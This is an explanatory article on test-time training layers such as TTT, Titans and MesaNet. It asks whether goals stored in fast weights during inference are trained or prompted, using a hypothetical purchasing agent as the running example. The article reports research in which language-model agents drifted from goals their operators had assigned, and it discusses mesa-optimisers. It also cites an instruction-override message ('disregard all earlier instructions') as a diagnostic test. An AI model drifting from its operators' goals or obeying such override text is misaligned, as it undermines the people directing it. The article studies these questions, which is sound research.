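# Test-time training layers and goals learned by gradient descent during inference

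## Prompted goals, trained goals and systems that train while they run

Test-time training is a family of machine learning methods in which part of a neural network keeps training while people use it. As a language model with test-time training layers processes a text, it adjusts a small set of its internal numbers, or weights, by gradient descent, the same procedure that trained the rest of the model. Researchers developed these layers to give models a compact memory for long documents, but the layers also raise a question about how to classify a model's goals. An ordinary language model pursues a goal either because its training instilled the goal or because its current input states it. When a test-time training layer processes an instruction, gradient descent can store information about it in the model's weights, as in training, but this happens during use and the result often disappears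 when the session ends. Whether such a goal counts as trained or prompted depends on how the two categories are defined.

### What changes in a language model, and when

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does to its input, and the *activations* are the numbers that the layers compute from a given input. A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

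*Training* sets the weights. The training program runs the model on an example and computes a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired one. It then takes a *gradient step* by calculating which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss and moving each weight slightly in that direction. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the learning rate as the multiplier that controls the size of these moves. *Inference* is using the trained model to turn inputs into outputs. In an ordinary language model, the weights don't change during inference.

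The *hidden state* carries information from the start of a text to its end. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes how it works in two designs. In a classic recurrent network, which processes one token at a time, the hidden state is a fixed-length list of activations, and it is the only thing that varies once training has ended. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, instead saves a *key* and a *value* for every token, so its store grows with the text. The key and value are lists of numbers, obtained by multiplying the token's representation by two different weight matrices. Attention then compares each new token with all the saved keys and blends the saved values, giving the most weight to the best matches. This comparison takes more computation as the text gets longer, so practical systems set a maximum length, the *context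 window*, and discard whatever falls outside it. The usable length can be even shorter, because a model's reasoning often gets worse well before the text reaches that limit (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

### The inner loop and the outer loop

In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) made the hidden state a small trainable model. As tokens arrive, the layer takes gradient steps on that model's weights and uses the updated model to compute its output. They called this process the *inner loop*. The *outer loop* is the ordinary training, before release, that sets all the other weights and shapes how the inner loop learns. They write that, from the perspective of the outer loop, the small model's weights are "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". Much of the difficulty about goals arises because the same numbers can be described as either weights or short-term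 memory.

The weights that the inner loop changes are called *fast weights*, and those that only the outer loop changes are called *slow weights*. The idea of weights that change during use goes back to the 1980s, according to *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) explains that in the modern version, the inner loop runs on every sequence during both training and inference, while the slow weights stay fixed at inference.

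*Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that divide a text into chunks of 4,096 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the inner loop takes gradient steps on the model's fast weights so that, given a token's key, they output something closer to that token's value. The *inner loss*, which these steps are meant to reduce, is called *key-value binding*. The model uses the updated weights to process later chunks. Between sequences, a *reset* returns the fast weights to their starting values, which the outer loop has learned.

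The outer loop reduces the model's error on its task, predicting the next token. Its gradients pass back through the inner loop's updates, so training adjusts the slow weights until those updates help with later predictions. The outer loop stops once the model is in use, but the inner loop keeps reducing its own loss, which doesn't measure how well the model predicts the next token.

### What counts as a goal

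A goal here means a state of a system that steers its behaviour towards an outcome across varied circumstances. The varied circumstances matter most, because a single choice can have other explanations. A program that picks the supplier with the lowest emissions once may have just picked the first name on a list. If it still picks the lowest-emission supplier when the order of the list, the prices and the products all change, it is much more plausible that it has a goal.

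Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for attributing goals to AI agents. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, steer through a grid of text symbols towards a goal square. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to the agent's performance, which suggests that the goal's position guided its moves more than any habit tied to particular layouts. But when the researchers added a useless key to the grid, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The researchers could also decode a coarse map of the agent's and the goal's positions from the model's activations. They argue for using such internal evidence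 alongside behaviour, because an agent may have a goal but lack the skill to reach it, or may perform well for a reason other than having the goal.

A system that has a goal under this definition may or may not want anything. Philosophical theories of desire add further conditions for wanting, and these conditions differ between theories.

### Prompted goals and trained goals

A *prompted goal* is one that a system pursues because its current input states or implies it. A *trained goal* is one that it pursues because training changed its weights, regardless of its current input. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, make much the same distinction between "prompt-based goals" and goals that a model acquires in pre-training or fine-tuning, a later round of training on narrower material.

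Their own experiments tested prompted goals. A language model played a portfolio manager in a simulated stock market, and its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, told it either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held or to maximise profit. It then received news items and emails favouring the opposite goal. On a scale of drift from the assigned goal, where 0 is none and 1 is the strongest possible, the 2024 models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal and between 0.51 and 0.93 with the profit goal. A more emphatic prompt sharply reduced the drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the profit-goal test with newer models and an emphatic prompt, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any of them.

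Pursuing a prompted goal this steadily does not make it a trained goal. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profit, but their context still contained the record of 15 profit-seeking steps, so their input remains the obvious source of the goal.

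In an ordinary language model, prompted and trained goals differ in at least five ways. The table compares both with an *absorbed goal*, which comes from the input and steers behaviour through changes the input made to the fast weights.

| | Prompted goal | Trained goal | Absorbed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Adding keys and values to a list | Gradient steps | Gradient steps |
| Timing | During use | Before release | During use |
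| Where it is stored | Activations | Slow weights | Fast weights |
| How long it lasts | While the text stays in the context | Until further training removes it | Until the reset, or until later updates overwrite it |
| Loss that produced it | None at the time | The training loss | The inner loss |

The rows on storage and duration reflect how people run these systems today. According to *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026), a pretrained model can hold new data either in a state that the frozen model computes afresh from its context or, after fine-tuning, in its weights. In coding assistants and similar agents, this state is very short-lived. Nothing persists at the inference layer between calls, so the client program reassembles the whole context for every call (*The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, 2026). A prompted goal in such an agent survives only because the program keeps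 resending the same words. A trained goal doesn't have to be resent and is present for every user.

A prompt triggers no gradient step, although the model generally learned to follow prompts during training. When developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, they score its outputs, and gradient steps adjust the weights to produce higher-scoring outputs. In key-value binding, gradient steps improve the match between keys and values, without scoring refusals, purchases or any other action. Any effect on the model's behaviour depends on how the slow weights use the result.

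If trained goals belong to a system in a way that prompted goals do not, it is hard to tell from an ordinary language model which of the five differences is responsible, because they nearly always occur together. Test-time training separates them. An absorbed goal has the learning rule of a trained goal and the timing of a prompted one, so people who think the learning rule is decisive must disagree about this case with people who think the timing is. Engineers can also change the inner loss, or leave out the reset, without changing the rest of the system.

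### The purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer uses a language model agent to buy parts. At the start of a long session, an employee tells the agent to prefer the supplier with the lowest emissions, even at a higher price. The agent works through catalogues, quotations and invoices for several hundred thousand tokens. Its attention reaches back 4,096 tokens, as in the models of Cai and colleagues, and it relies on fast weights for everything older. Late in the session, it needs steel brackets and must choose between two suppliers. The cheaper one has higher emissions, and the employee's instruction is now far outside the attention window.

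Nothing later in the session may repeat the instruction, since a repetition could bring it back within attention's reach. Putting the instruction in the system prompt would not keep it within reach, because agent software places the system prompt at the front of the context for every inference, as *Context Compaction Theory* notes, and the front of a very long context is furthest from the token that the model is processing. The session also has to be much longer than one attention window, because each layer can pass information along by up to one window. In a model with 24 layers, the depth of the larger model that Cai and colleagues trained, attention alone could in principle relay information across about 98,000 tokens.

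If the agent buys the low-emission brackets, the cause could be the text in its attention window rather than its fast weights. The window includes its latest purchases, and if those were all low-emission, the agent may be continuing the pattern. The stock-trading experiments make this a serious possibility. When Arike and colleagues replaced a long stretch of trading with filler of the same length, nearly all drift scores fell substantially, so distance alone explained little of the drift. Filling the context with examples of off-task replies raised the scores again, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Menon and colleagues found that several models that resisted direct pressure still drifted when their context contained the transcript of a weaker model that had drifted. A fair test of the purchasing agent would therefore keep the recent text the same and reset only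 the fast weights. If the agent then went back to buying on price, that would show the preference had been stored in the fast weights.

### Three meanings of "a goal learned during inference"

The phrase "goals learned by gradient descent during inference" can refer to the inner loss itself, a stored record that someone stated a goal, or a new disposition to pursue that goal.

In sense (a), the purchasing agent's goal would be to map keys to values accurately. This usage has some appeal, because the error in that mapping is the only thing the inner gradient steps literally reduce. But although this target operates during inference, it was not learned there. The inner loss has the same form whether the session opens with an instruction about emissions or a soup recipe, and the slow weights that define the keys and values were in place before release. On the working definition, the target is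 at most a goal of the update process, since the outcome it favours is a small error inside a layer, which has no connection with suppliers.

In sense (b), which concerns memory, the fast weights hold a record of the instruction if they enable the agent to say late in the session what the employee asked for. This can easily fail. The larger model of Cai and colleagues averaged 27.9% on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, at lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and that was the best result among the models of fixed memory size that they compared. A likely cause, which Kim and Kothari (2026) point out in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, is that training a model to predict the next token does not explicitly require an early fact to stay accessible after many later updates. They gave an existing test-time training model extra outer-loop training with questions about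 facts from a simulated world, asked at least 4,096 tokens after the relevant event. Its accuracy on BABILong, which hides simple facts in long irrelevant text, rose to 31.1%, against 25.6% after extra training on the event text alone. They do not attribute the gain to the delay itself, since practice at answering questions of any kind may account for part of it. They also distinguish retaining a fact from revising it. If the employee later withdraws the instruction about emissions, the agent should remember the withdrawal and not just the original instruction.

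Sense (c) concerns conduct: the agent has the disposition if it keeps choosing low-emission suppliers across new products, price gaps and wordings without reminders. A record does not guarantee this. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, when the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over from a model that had drifted, they typically appeared to identify the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Those goals were prompted, but models with fast weights could have the same difficulty. Conversely, an agent could reliably buy the cleaner brackets but be unable to describe any instruction when asked.

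The disposition could also arise in two ways that produce the same purchases. The fast weights might store a record of the instruction, and the slow weights, already trained to follow instructions, might act on it as they would if it were in the attention window. In that case, the disposition to follow instructions is not new, and only the location of the record is unusual. Or the updates might have changed the agent's choices directly, so that it favors cleaner suppliers whether or not anything in the model still represents an instruction. A later message telling the agent to disregard all earlier instructions could help distinguish the two. It should end the preference if the agent is following a remembered instruction, but might not if the updates changed the choices themselves. In both cases a state in the fast weights steers the purchases, which is enough for an absorbed goal, but someone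 who requires the disposition itself to be new has reason to accept only the second case.

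## A hidden state that is itself a trained model: the TTT layer

The purchasing agent's instruction can survive in the fast weights only if some layer writes information about it when it arrives and reads that information back much later, when the agent chooses a supplier. The test-time training (TTT) layer, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, writes by taking a gradient step on the weights of a small model and reads by running that model as usual.

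### How the layer writes and reads

Any layer that carries information along a text needs a starting state, a rule for changing the state and a rule for producing an output from it. In attention, the state is the list of saved keys and values. In a TTT layer, it is W, the weights of a small model f. When token t reaches the layer as a list of numbers x_t, the layer takes one gradient step:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

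Here ℓ is the inner loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to W, and η is the learning rate. The layer then runs f with the new weights to get its output. Since W stays the same size however long the text is, each token takes the same amount of computation, unlike in attention.

A loss needs a target, and a text being read comes without labels. One solution is to corrupt x_t and train f to restore the original. Sun and colleagues started from this idea but let training decide which parts of the token f should see and which it should restore. A matrix θ_K turns the token into a key, a second matrix θ_V turns it into a value, and the loss is the squared distance between the value and what f outputs when given the key:

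ℓ(W; x_t) = ‖f(θ_K x_t; W) − θ_V x_t‖²

The paper includes θ_V because perhaps not everything in a token is worth remembering. A third matrix, θ_Q, produces a *query*, which the layer uses for reading, so the layer's output is f(θ_Q x_t; W_t). Because the key and the query come from different matrices, the layer can store one kind of information from a token and use the same token to look up another.

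The three matrices are slow weights, so the outer loop sets them. The inner gradient step is differentiable, so the outer loop can take gradients of gradients. It calculates how a small change to θ_K would alter the update to W, and how that would affect later outputs and the error in predicting the next token. Each choice of matrices defines a different reconstruction task, so the outer loop in effect chooses the task. The outer loop also learns the starting weights W_0 and a small function that computes the learning rate from the current token. A trained layer can therefore take a large step on some tokens and a tiny one on others, so in principle an instruction could change W more than the boilerplate on an invoice does.

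Sun and colleagues tested two versions of f, a single matrix (TTT-Linear) and a two-layer network (TTT-MLP). Taking gradient steps one after another is slow on modern chips, so both versions process tokens in groups of 16 and compute all the gradients in a group from the weights at the start of that group.

Most of these ingredients are older. Hinton and Plaut wrote about fast weights in 1987, and in 1992 Schmidhuber proposed using a slow network to program the weights of a fast one. Dynamic evaluation, which Krause and colleagues applied to language models in 2018, fine-tunes the model on the test text. Test-time training, in the form Sun and colleagues developed in 2020, trains the model separately on each test input, using a task that needs no labels, before making a prediction. Researchers had designed that task by hand, and the main novelty in 2024 was to have the outer loop learn it.

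### Two tokens, worked through

Let f be multiplication by a 2×2 matrix W, let W_0 be all zeros, and let η be 1/2. The 1/2 cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating a square, and for a key k and value v the update becomes

W_t = W_{t−1} + (v − W_{t−1}k)kᵀ

The term in brackets is the error, the value minus what the memory currently returns for that key. Multiplying the error by kᵀ, the key written as a row, gives a correction in the direction of the key, which is added to W.

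Token 1 has key (1, 0) and value (0, 1). The memory is empty and returns (0, 0), so the error is equal to the full value. After the gradient step, W has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and a query with (1, 0) returns the stored value, (0, 1).

Token 2 has key (0.6, 0.8) and value (1, 0). Its key partly overlaps with the first one, so the memory already returns (0, 0.6) for it, and the error is (1, −0.6). The step changes the rows of W to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.64, −0.48). Querying with (0.6, 0.8) now returns exactly (1, 0), but querying with (1, 0) returns (0.6, 0.64) instead of (0, 1). The first token's value has shrunk by about a third, and part of the second token's value has been mixed in. If the two keys had been perpendicular, the step would have left the first association unchanged, and if they had been identical, the second would have replaced it completely.

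Suppose the key (1, 0) stands for choosing a supplier, and the two coordinates of a value stand for low price and low emissions. Token 1 is the employee's instruction, and token 2 might come from an invoice that advertises a discount. When the agent later chooses a supplier, its memory returns nearly equal values, 0.6 for price and 0.64 for emissions. Features in real models don't have such tidy labels, but the arithmetic shows how an instruction could weaken without anyone withdrawing it.

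Each step in the example corrects the entire error at the key, a fraction of 1, but real layers take much smaller steps. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, measured the corresponding fraction in two released TTT-Linear models and found medians between about 0.001 and 0.04, depending on the layer. Under the plain rule with a fraction of 0.01, a new value would have to arrive about 69 times under the same key to remove half of the old one. A single invoice would then change little of what the layer had stored, but a single instruction would also be stored only weakly.

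Hu points out that these figures don't give a revision time for a real model, because the released layers also rescale the memory's output before comparing it with the target, which changes the update. When Hu removed the part of the update that comes from the memory's own prediction (the source of the −0.6 in the example), the models' perplexity, a measure of how uncertain they are about the next token, rose by only about 3%. But the test text was *War and Peace*, and Hu did not test how these models handle a text that explicitly changes a fact.

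### From the 2024 results to the designs of 2026

The models in the 2024 experiments had between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues compared them with a transformer and with Mamba, then one of the most popular recurrent networks. TTT-Linear performed about as well as Mamba with 2,000 tokens of context and better with 8,000. Tokens late in a long text should be easier to predict because the model has more context. In the best-known result, on books, perplexity kept falling up to 32,000 tokens for both TTT models and the transformer, but stopped falling after 16,000 for Mamba. For the same amount of computation, TTT-MLP did worse than TTT-Linear on short texts and better on long ones, as one would expect of a larger memory. It was also slow in practice, because moving its larger state in and out of a chip's memory takes time.

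Engineers can also add TTT layers to a trained model. In *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*, Dalal, Koceja and colleagues (2025) added them to a video model with 5 billion parameters that could produce only three-second clips, then fine-tuned it on about seven hours of *Tom and Jerry* cartoons. Human judges preferred the resulting videos to those from several other recurrent designs by 34 points on the Elo rating scale, which comes from chess. Attention covered each three-second segment separately, and only the TTT layers spanned the whole one-minute video of more than 300,000 tokens. The purchasing agent divides work between attention and TTT layers in a similar way.

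The papers from 2026 are mostly about whether a neural network is worth using as a memory. The worked example uses the update from DeltaNet, an earlier design whose memory is a single matrix. A later version, Gated DeltaNet, adds a learned rate of forgetting. In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) varied the components of a TTT layer one at a time. A small initial learning rate, some decay of the fast weights and a single nonlinear layer all helped, while deeper memories tended to hurt. Their best variant only matched Gated DeltaNet at 410 million and 1.45 billion parameters.

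Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTT*, found a likely reason. They took a fixed set of keys and values from a pretrained transformer and fitted two memories to it, a single matrix and a two-layer network. After one pass through the data, the matrix could reach a lower error, and the network did better only with more passes. A TTT layer normally gets only one pass, because it processes the text once. They also tested language models with about 0.5 billion parameters. Models with a nonlinear memory that took account of its earlier writes found a hidden item in a long text 28% of the time. This rose to 38% when the memory ignored earlier writes and computed every update from its starting weights. When each layer of the memory had its own target to learn, accuracy rose to 50%, compared with 72% for a transformer with full attention.

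*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) speeds up training. Each gradient step depends on all the steps before it, so the method guesses the whole sequence of gradients and then refines the guess in parallel, usually twice. A model with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times as fast as TTT-MLP, but still at about a third of the speed of the matrix-memory designs. At 1.3 billion parameters, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.21, better than Gated DeltaNet's 15.78 but worse than a transformer's 15.04. On a task of extracting facts from web pages, it scored 62.8%, compared with 59.0% for Gated DeltaNet and 75.3% for the transformer. With 32,000 tokens of context, it found 14.7% of hidden items, and Gated DeltaNet found 17.5%. These comparisons rest on one training run per configuration, so the small differences may not be reliable.

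So far, TTT layers compete with the best recurrent networks but retain specific details less well than attention does. An instruction given once, a few hundred thousand tokens earlier, is the kind of detail they may lose.

Models built on these layers nonetheless depend heavily on the inner updates. When Hu switched off all of them, perplexity rose from 12.8 to 54.2 in the smaller TTT-Linear model and from 11.3 to 50.6 in the larger. This complicates the earlier test of the purchasing agent, which relied on resetting the fast weights. An agent that has lost its fast weights may do worse at everything, including following a preference that it still has. A better test would replace the fast weights with those from a second session, identical to the first except that the employee never gave the instruction.

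### What the layer is trained to do

The inner loss measures how well the hidden state binds each key to its value, regardless of what they represent or which value is paired with which key. If the instruction in the worked example had favoured low prices and the invoice had praised low emissions, the two values would be swapped, but the inner loss would fall by the same amount at each step, and the gradient steps would have stored the opposite preference equally well.

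What the layer stores depends on the projections, which the outer loop trains to help predict the next token. The fast weights store information about the employee's instruction only if θ_V preserves it, and the layer retrieves that information at the right moment only if the query for choosing a supplier resembles the key under which it was stored. Outer-loop training favors projections that make this possible only if the training texts often contain early instructions that help predict much later words.

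Kim and Kothari's experiment with delayed questions about a simulated world is informative because they changed only the outer loss and left the inner learning rule as it was. During training, they asked each question on a temporary copy of the session and then discarded the copy, so the answers never entered the model's later input. The outer loss included the error on the answer as well as the usual next-token prediction error.

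The model with TTT layers improved on BABILong from 21.5% accuracy before any extra training to the 31.1% mentioned earlier, though it still reached only 19.6% on the longest texts tested, about 8,000 tokens. For a DeltaNet model, the benefit over ordinary extra training was 1.3 percentage points, too small to rule out chance. These modest gains mean that the same kind of gradient step and form of inner loss can produce a more useful memory when the outer loop's training objective changes. The questions were about where things were and what they were like. To train a memory for goals in the same way, a developer would have to score later choices, such as whether the agent still buys the cleaner brackets after 100,000 tokens of invoices.

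*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) changes the inner target from reconstruction to the model's own representation of the next position in the text. This brings the inner loss closer to the outer one, but the inner loss is still about text, not suppliers.

### The inner loop as a mesa-optimiser

In sense (a) of a goal learned during inference, the goal is the inner loss. The closest established concept is the *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that itself optimises for something. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, and *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) applies it to optimisers that emerge inside trained networks.

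von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, use the word for a process that a network acquires through training, as opposed to one that its designers built in. They trained transformers to predict sequences generated by simple simulated systems, such as one in which each observation is a fixed matrix times the previous one. Inside the trained transformers they found a calculation that corresponded to gradient steps on a squared-error loss, fitted to the part of the sequence seen so far. Nobody had programmed those steps. The transformer's weights stayed fixed throughout, and the weights of the small predictor that it was fitting existed only as activations.

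It is uncertain how far this extends beyond such simple settings. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a trained transformer performs exactly one step of gradient descent on a loss of this kind when the data satisfy one condition, but that in general it does not perform plain gradient descent on that loss.

The designers of a TTT layer wrote gradient descent into it, so it is not a mesa-optimiser by the definition of von Oswald and colleagues (2023). It resembles one in that the outer loop learned the matrices that define its objective. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for its own, closely related design, where training discovers the objectives that the layers optimise during use but not the optimisers. Someone who uses the term because training may produce objectives that no designer chose has a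 reason to apply it to TTT layers, but someone interested in how optimisation itself can emerge from training does not. In both cases the earlier objection to sense (a) stands, because the objective was not learned during the session.

MesaNet is also the limiting case of the inner loop. At each token, a TTT layer takes one step towards a lower inner loss, while MesaNet finds the matrix that best fits all the keys and values so far, with a small penalty on large entries and less weight on older tokens. For the two tokens in the worked example, three ways of updating the memory give different results. The exact fit in the last row assumes a negligible penalty and no forgetting.

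| Update | Result for (1, 0), where the stored value was (0, 1) | Result for (0.6, 0.8), where the stored value was (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step after another | (0.6, 0.64) | (1, 0) |
| Both gradients taken at W_0 | (0.6, 1) | (1, 0.6) |
| Exact best fit | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The middle row shows the result when both tokens fall into the same group, so each update is computed without the other. A simplified form of attention would return the same result. The exact fit keeps both values, because a 2×2 matrix can map two keys that point in different directions to two separate values. But if the employee asked first for low emissions and later for low prices under the same key, the exact fit would return the average of the two instructions, while the step-by-step rule in the worked example would return only the latest.

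A better fit to the inner loss can therefore mean worse behaviour, and forgetting prevents this. An earlier version of the layer could not be trained with forgetting, which made its perplexity about 23% higher in a model with 400 million parameters. Even with forgetting, solving the inner problem exactly brings only a small advantage. In models with a billion parameters, von Oswald and colleagues (2025) measured a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 11.49 for MesaNet and 11.58 for Gated DeltaNet, which takes a single gradient step per token. On tasks that require recalling information from the context, MesaNet scored 41.8%, Gated DeltaNet 39.5% and a transformer 52.3%. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) reports that extra inner steps lowered the inner loss of existing TTT models but made their predictions worse. It is more natural to regard the inner loss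 as a means, which the outer loop tuned for a particular amount of optimisation, than as the model's goal. If it were the goal, these models would do better at their work when they pursued their goal less thoroughly.

MesaNet also challenges the view that gradient descent is what makes a goal a trained one. The layer keeps two running sums, one of values multiplied by keys and one of keys multiplied by keys, and adds to both as each token arrives. When a query comes in, a solver uses the sums to calculate what the best-fitting matrix would have returned, though the layer never stores that matrix. The solver runs for up to 30 rounds, which change only a temporary version of the query, not the sums. An instruction stored in this way has changed the state by addition, much as a prompt adds to attention's list, yet it has been fitted more closely than a gradient step would fit it. MesaNet should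 therefore count if gradient descent matters because it fits a model to data. If only literal gradient steps count, two agents could make the same purchases for almost the same reasons, yet only one would have a trained goal.

### Why the authors call it both training and a hidden state

Sun and colleagues call the updates to W "training", although they regard W as just a hidden state from the perspective of the outer loop. Both descriptions are accurate, since the first is about how W changes and the second is about its role in the larger network.

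The case for calling the inner loop "training" is that it has a dataset (the text), examples (the tokens), a loss, a learning rate and starting weights, and that techniques from ordinary training, such as processing examples in small groups, improve it. It also learns measurably. In a model with 125 million parameters, one gradient step lowered the loss on the current token, and the advantage of the updated weights over the starting weights grew as the text went on. Sun and colleagues describe the inner loop as one level below regular training, with a single text as its dataset instead of a collection of texts.

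The case for calling W a hidden state rests on its role in the network. A TTT layer turns one sequence into another, as attention or any recurrent layer does, and W is an intermediate result on the way. In the paper's example code, the outer loop's optimiser has access to θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q but not to W, which the layer creates afresh for every text. The fastest implementation doesn't compute most of the intermediate versions of W. It rearranges the algebra to get the same outputs for each group of 16 tokens, and calculates W only at the end of the group.

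W can still count as trained even though the text and the slow weights completely determine it, because ordinary training also produces the same weights when given the same data in the same order, the same starting point and the same random numbers. The more important difference is that the outer loop carries its parameters over from one text to the next, while the inner loop starts again from W_0. W itself includes both parameters and hidden states, since the outer loop learns W_0 as a parameter, while W_1 and everything after it are hidden states.

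Loo and colleagues build the division into their design by writing the fast weights as W_0 plus a change, ΔW, which they reset to zero at the start of every sequence. ΔW contains whatever the purchasing agent's memory has stored from the employee's instruction. The slow weights contain W_0, the projections that determined what to store, and the dispositions that turn it into purchases.

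## Titans: a memory that stores what surprises it

A plain TTT layer has no way to let old material fade, and a token affects its fast weights only when the layer processes it. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) changes both properties. Its design starts from the observation that people remember surprising events better than routine ones, so the size of each write to its memory depends on how badly the memory predicted the input. For the purchasing agent, the strength of the record therefore depends partly on how unexpected the employee's instruction was.

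### Surprise, momentum and forgetting

The inner loss ℓ is again key-value binding. If M_t stands for the weights of the memory after token t, the update has two lines:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t)M_{t−1} + S_t

The letters have different meanings than in the TTT layer. Here θ_t is the step size, η_t sets how much of the previous update carries over, and α_t sets how much of the old memory to erase. The model computes all three from the current token, using functions trained by the outer loop.

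Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient ∇ℓ the *surprise*, because it grows with the memory's error on the current token.

The term S_t is *momentum*, which is standard in ordinary training. *Titans* adds it because the gradient can shrink to almost nothing after a few surprising tokens, so the memory would miss whatever came next. Suppose one token produces a large gradient, the following tokens produce none, and η_t stays at 0.9. The memory then receives the full step, 0.9 of it at the next token, 0.81 at the one after, and so on, adding up to ten times the original step if nothing is erased. But these repeated steps all store the earlier token. A later token still contributes only its own gradient, so momentum does not obviously keep the memory from missing it. If the employee opens with an odd remark and then gives the instruction, momentum strengthens the record of the remark. *ATLAS*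 (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that Titans can miss the context by memorising individual tokens.

The *forgetting gate* α_t sets how much of the memory is erased at each token, from none at 0 to all at 1. Even at 0.001, an old write loses half its strength in about 700 tokens. For half of it to survive 300,000 tokens, α_t would have to average about 0.000002, or η_t would have to stay within about 0.000002 of 1.

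### Memory as a context

Titans comes in three variants. In *memory as a context*, which did best on long texts, the model cuts the text into segments and processes each one with three components. Attention covers the current segment. The long-term memory M keeps learning during use. The *persistent memory* is a short list of vectors, p_1 to p_N, learned in the outer loop and fixed during use.

For each new segment, the model queries M with the segment's tokens and gets back a set of vectors, h. It then joins the persistent vectors, h and the segment into one sequence and runs attention over it. The model uses the attention output, rather than the raw text, to update M through the update rule. Finally, it queries M again with that output and combines the result with the attention output. Attention can therefore ignore what the memory returned, and it also shapes what the memory stores next.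 The other two variants run the memory alongside attention or place it as a separate layer before attention.

The purchasing instruction would pass through this system in five steps.

| Step | In the purchasing agent | Support in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Attention processes the segment that contains the instruction | Follows from the design |
| Write | Gradient steps store attention's output in M | Follows from the design, but nobody measured what a given sentence leaves in M |
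| Leave the window | Later segments replace the first one | Follows from the design |
| Retrieve | A segment with quotations for brackets queries M | Shown for facts planted in long texts |
| Act | Attention combines the result with the quotations, and the agent picks a supplier | Inference |

The evidence that Titans can retrieve stored information is strong when a question asks for it. In three versions of a test that hides one item in 16,000 tokens of text, the memory-as-context model found the item 98.4%, 97.4% and 95.2% of the time, compared with 88.4%, 4.4% and 0% for a TTT layer. On BABILong, a small Titans model fine-tuned for the benchmark outperformed GPT-4, and Behrouz and colleagues report that the design scales to contexts of more than two million tokens. However, these tests end with a question that asks for the stored information. The purchasing agent gets no question about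 emissions when the bracket quotations arrive, so the quotations themselves have to serve as the cue.

### An agent that follows an instruction it can no longer see

In *Decision Titan*, Waide and Lieck (2026) tested the last two steps together in a very small agent. They put a Titans memory into a three-layer transformer that learns to act from recorded examples. In their task, X-Maze, the agent receives up to ten instructions, each a number from 0 to 9, waits, and then must carry them out in order. The agent loses one point for each mistake. Attention reached back only five time steps, while the longest waits lasted 100, so the agent could succeed only by using its memory.

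It succeeded only when the environment supplied a suitable cue. In the easiest version, each instruction arrived with a position label, and the same label reappeared when the agent had to act. The agent scored a perfect 0. When the label appeared only at the time of acting, it lost between 0.16 and 0.72 points on average. When it received only a signal to begin, it lost more than 5.5 points, compared with 9 for random choices. Waide and Lieck attribute this to the mismatch between queries and stored keys, since a starting signal resembles none of the instructions. A bracket quotation could fail as a cue in the same way.

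Each training run also stayed at chance level and then jumped abruptly to a perfect score, at a time that varied between runs. In this set-up, outer-loop gradients did not pass between chunks of the episode, so a later success could not directly reinforce an early write to memory. Waide and Lieck conclude that a useful trace had to form in the memory by chance before the model could learn to use it. The model learned the task sooner with four parallel memories than with one.

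Momentum turned out to be important for keeping old writes in memory, which isn't the reason the original paper gave for using it. With momentum, all runs learned to bridge a wait of about 50 steps, and 40% learned to bridge 100. Without it, none did in the same training time. In one successful agent, the forgetting gate stood at about 0.3, which alone would have cut the first write to 0.056% of its original size over the 21 updates before the agent needed it. But one of the agent's four memories kept its momentum at about 0.95. Under the update rule, ignoring corrections from later gradients, a single write would then be about 1.3 times its original size after 21 updates, because momentum keeps adding it again.

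A state in the fast weights steered this agent's actions, but it is a weak example of an absorbed goal. The agent had learned from 10,000 perfect episodes to repeat whatever instructions it received, so its tendency to follow instructions was in the slow weights, and the fast weights held only the instructions themselves. The circumstances also hardly varied. The longest-trained agents handled waits of up to 175 steps but failed on longer ones, probably because every later update slightly disturbed the memory even when there was nothing worth storing.

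### Being hard to predict is not being valued

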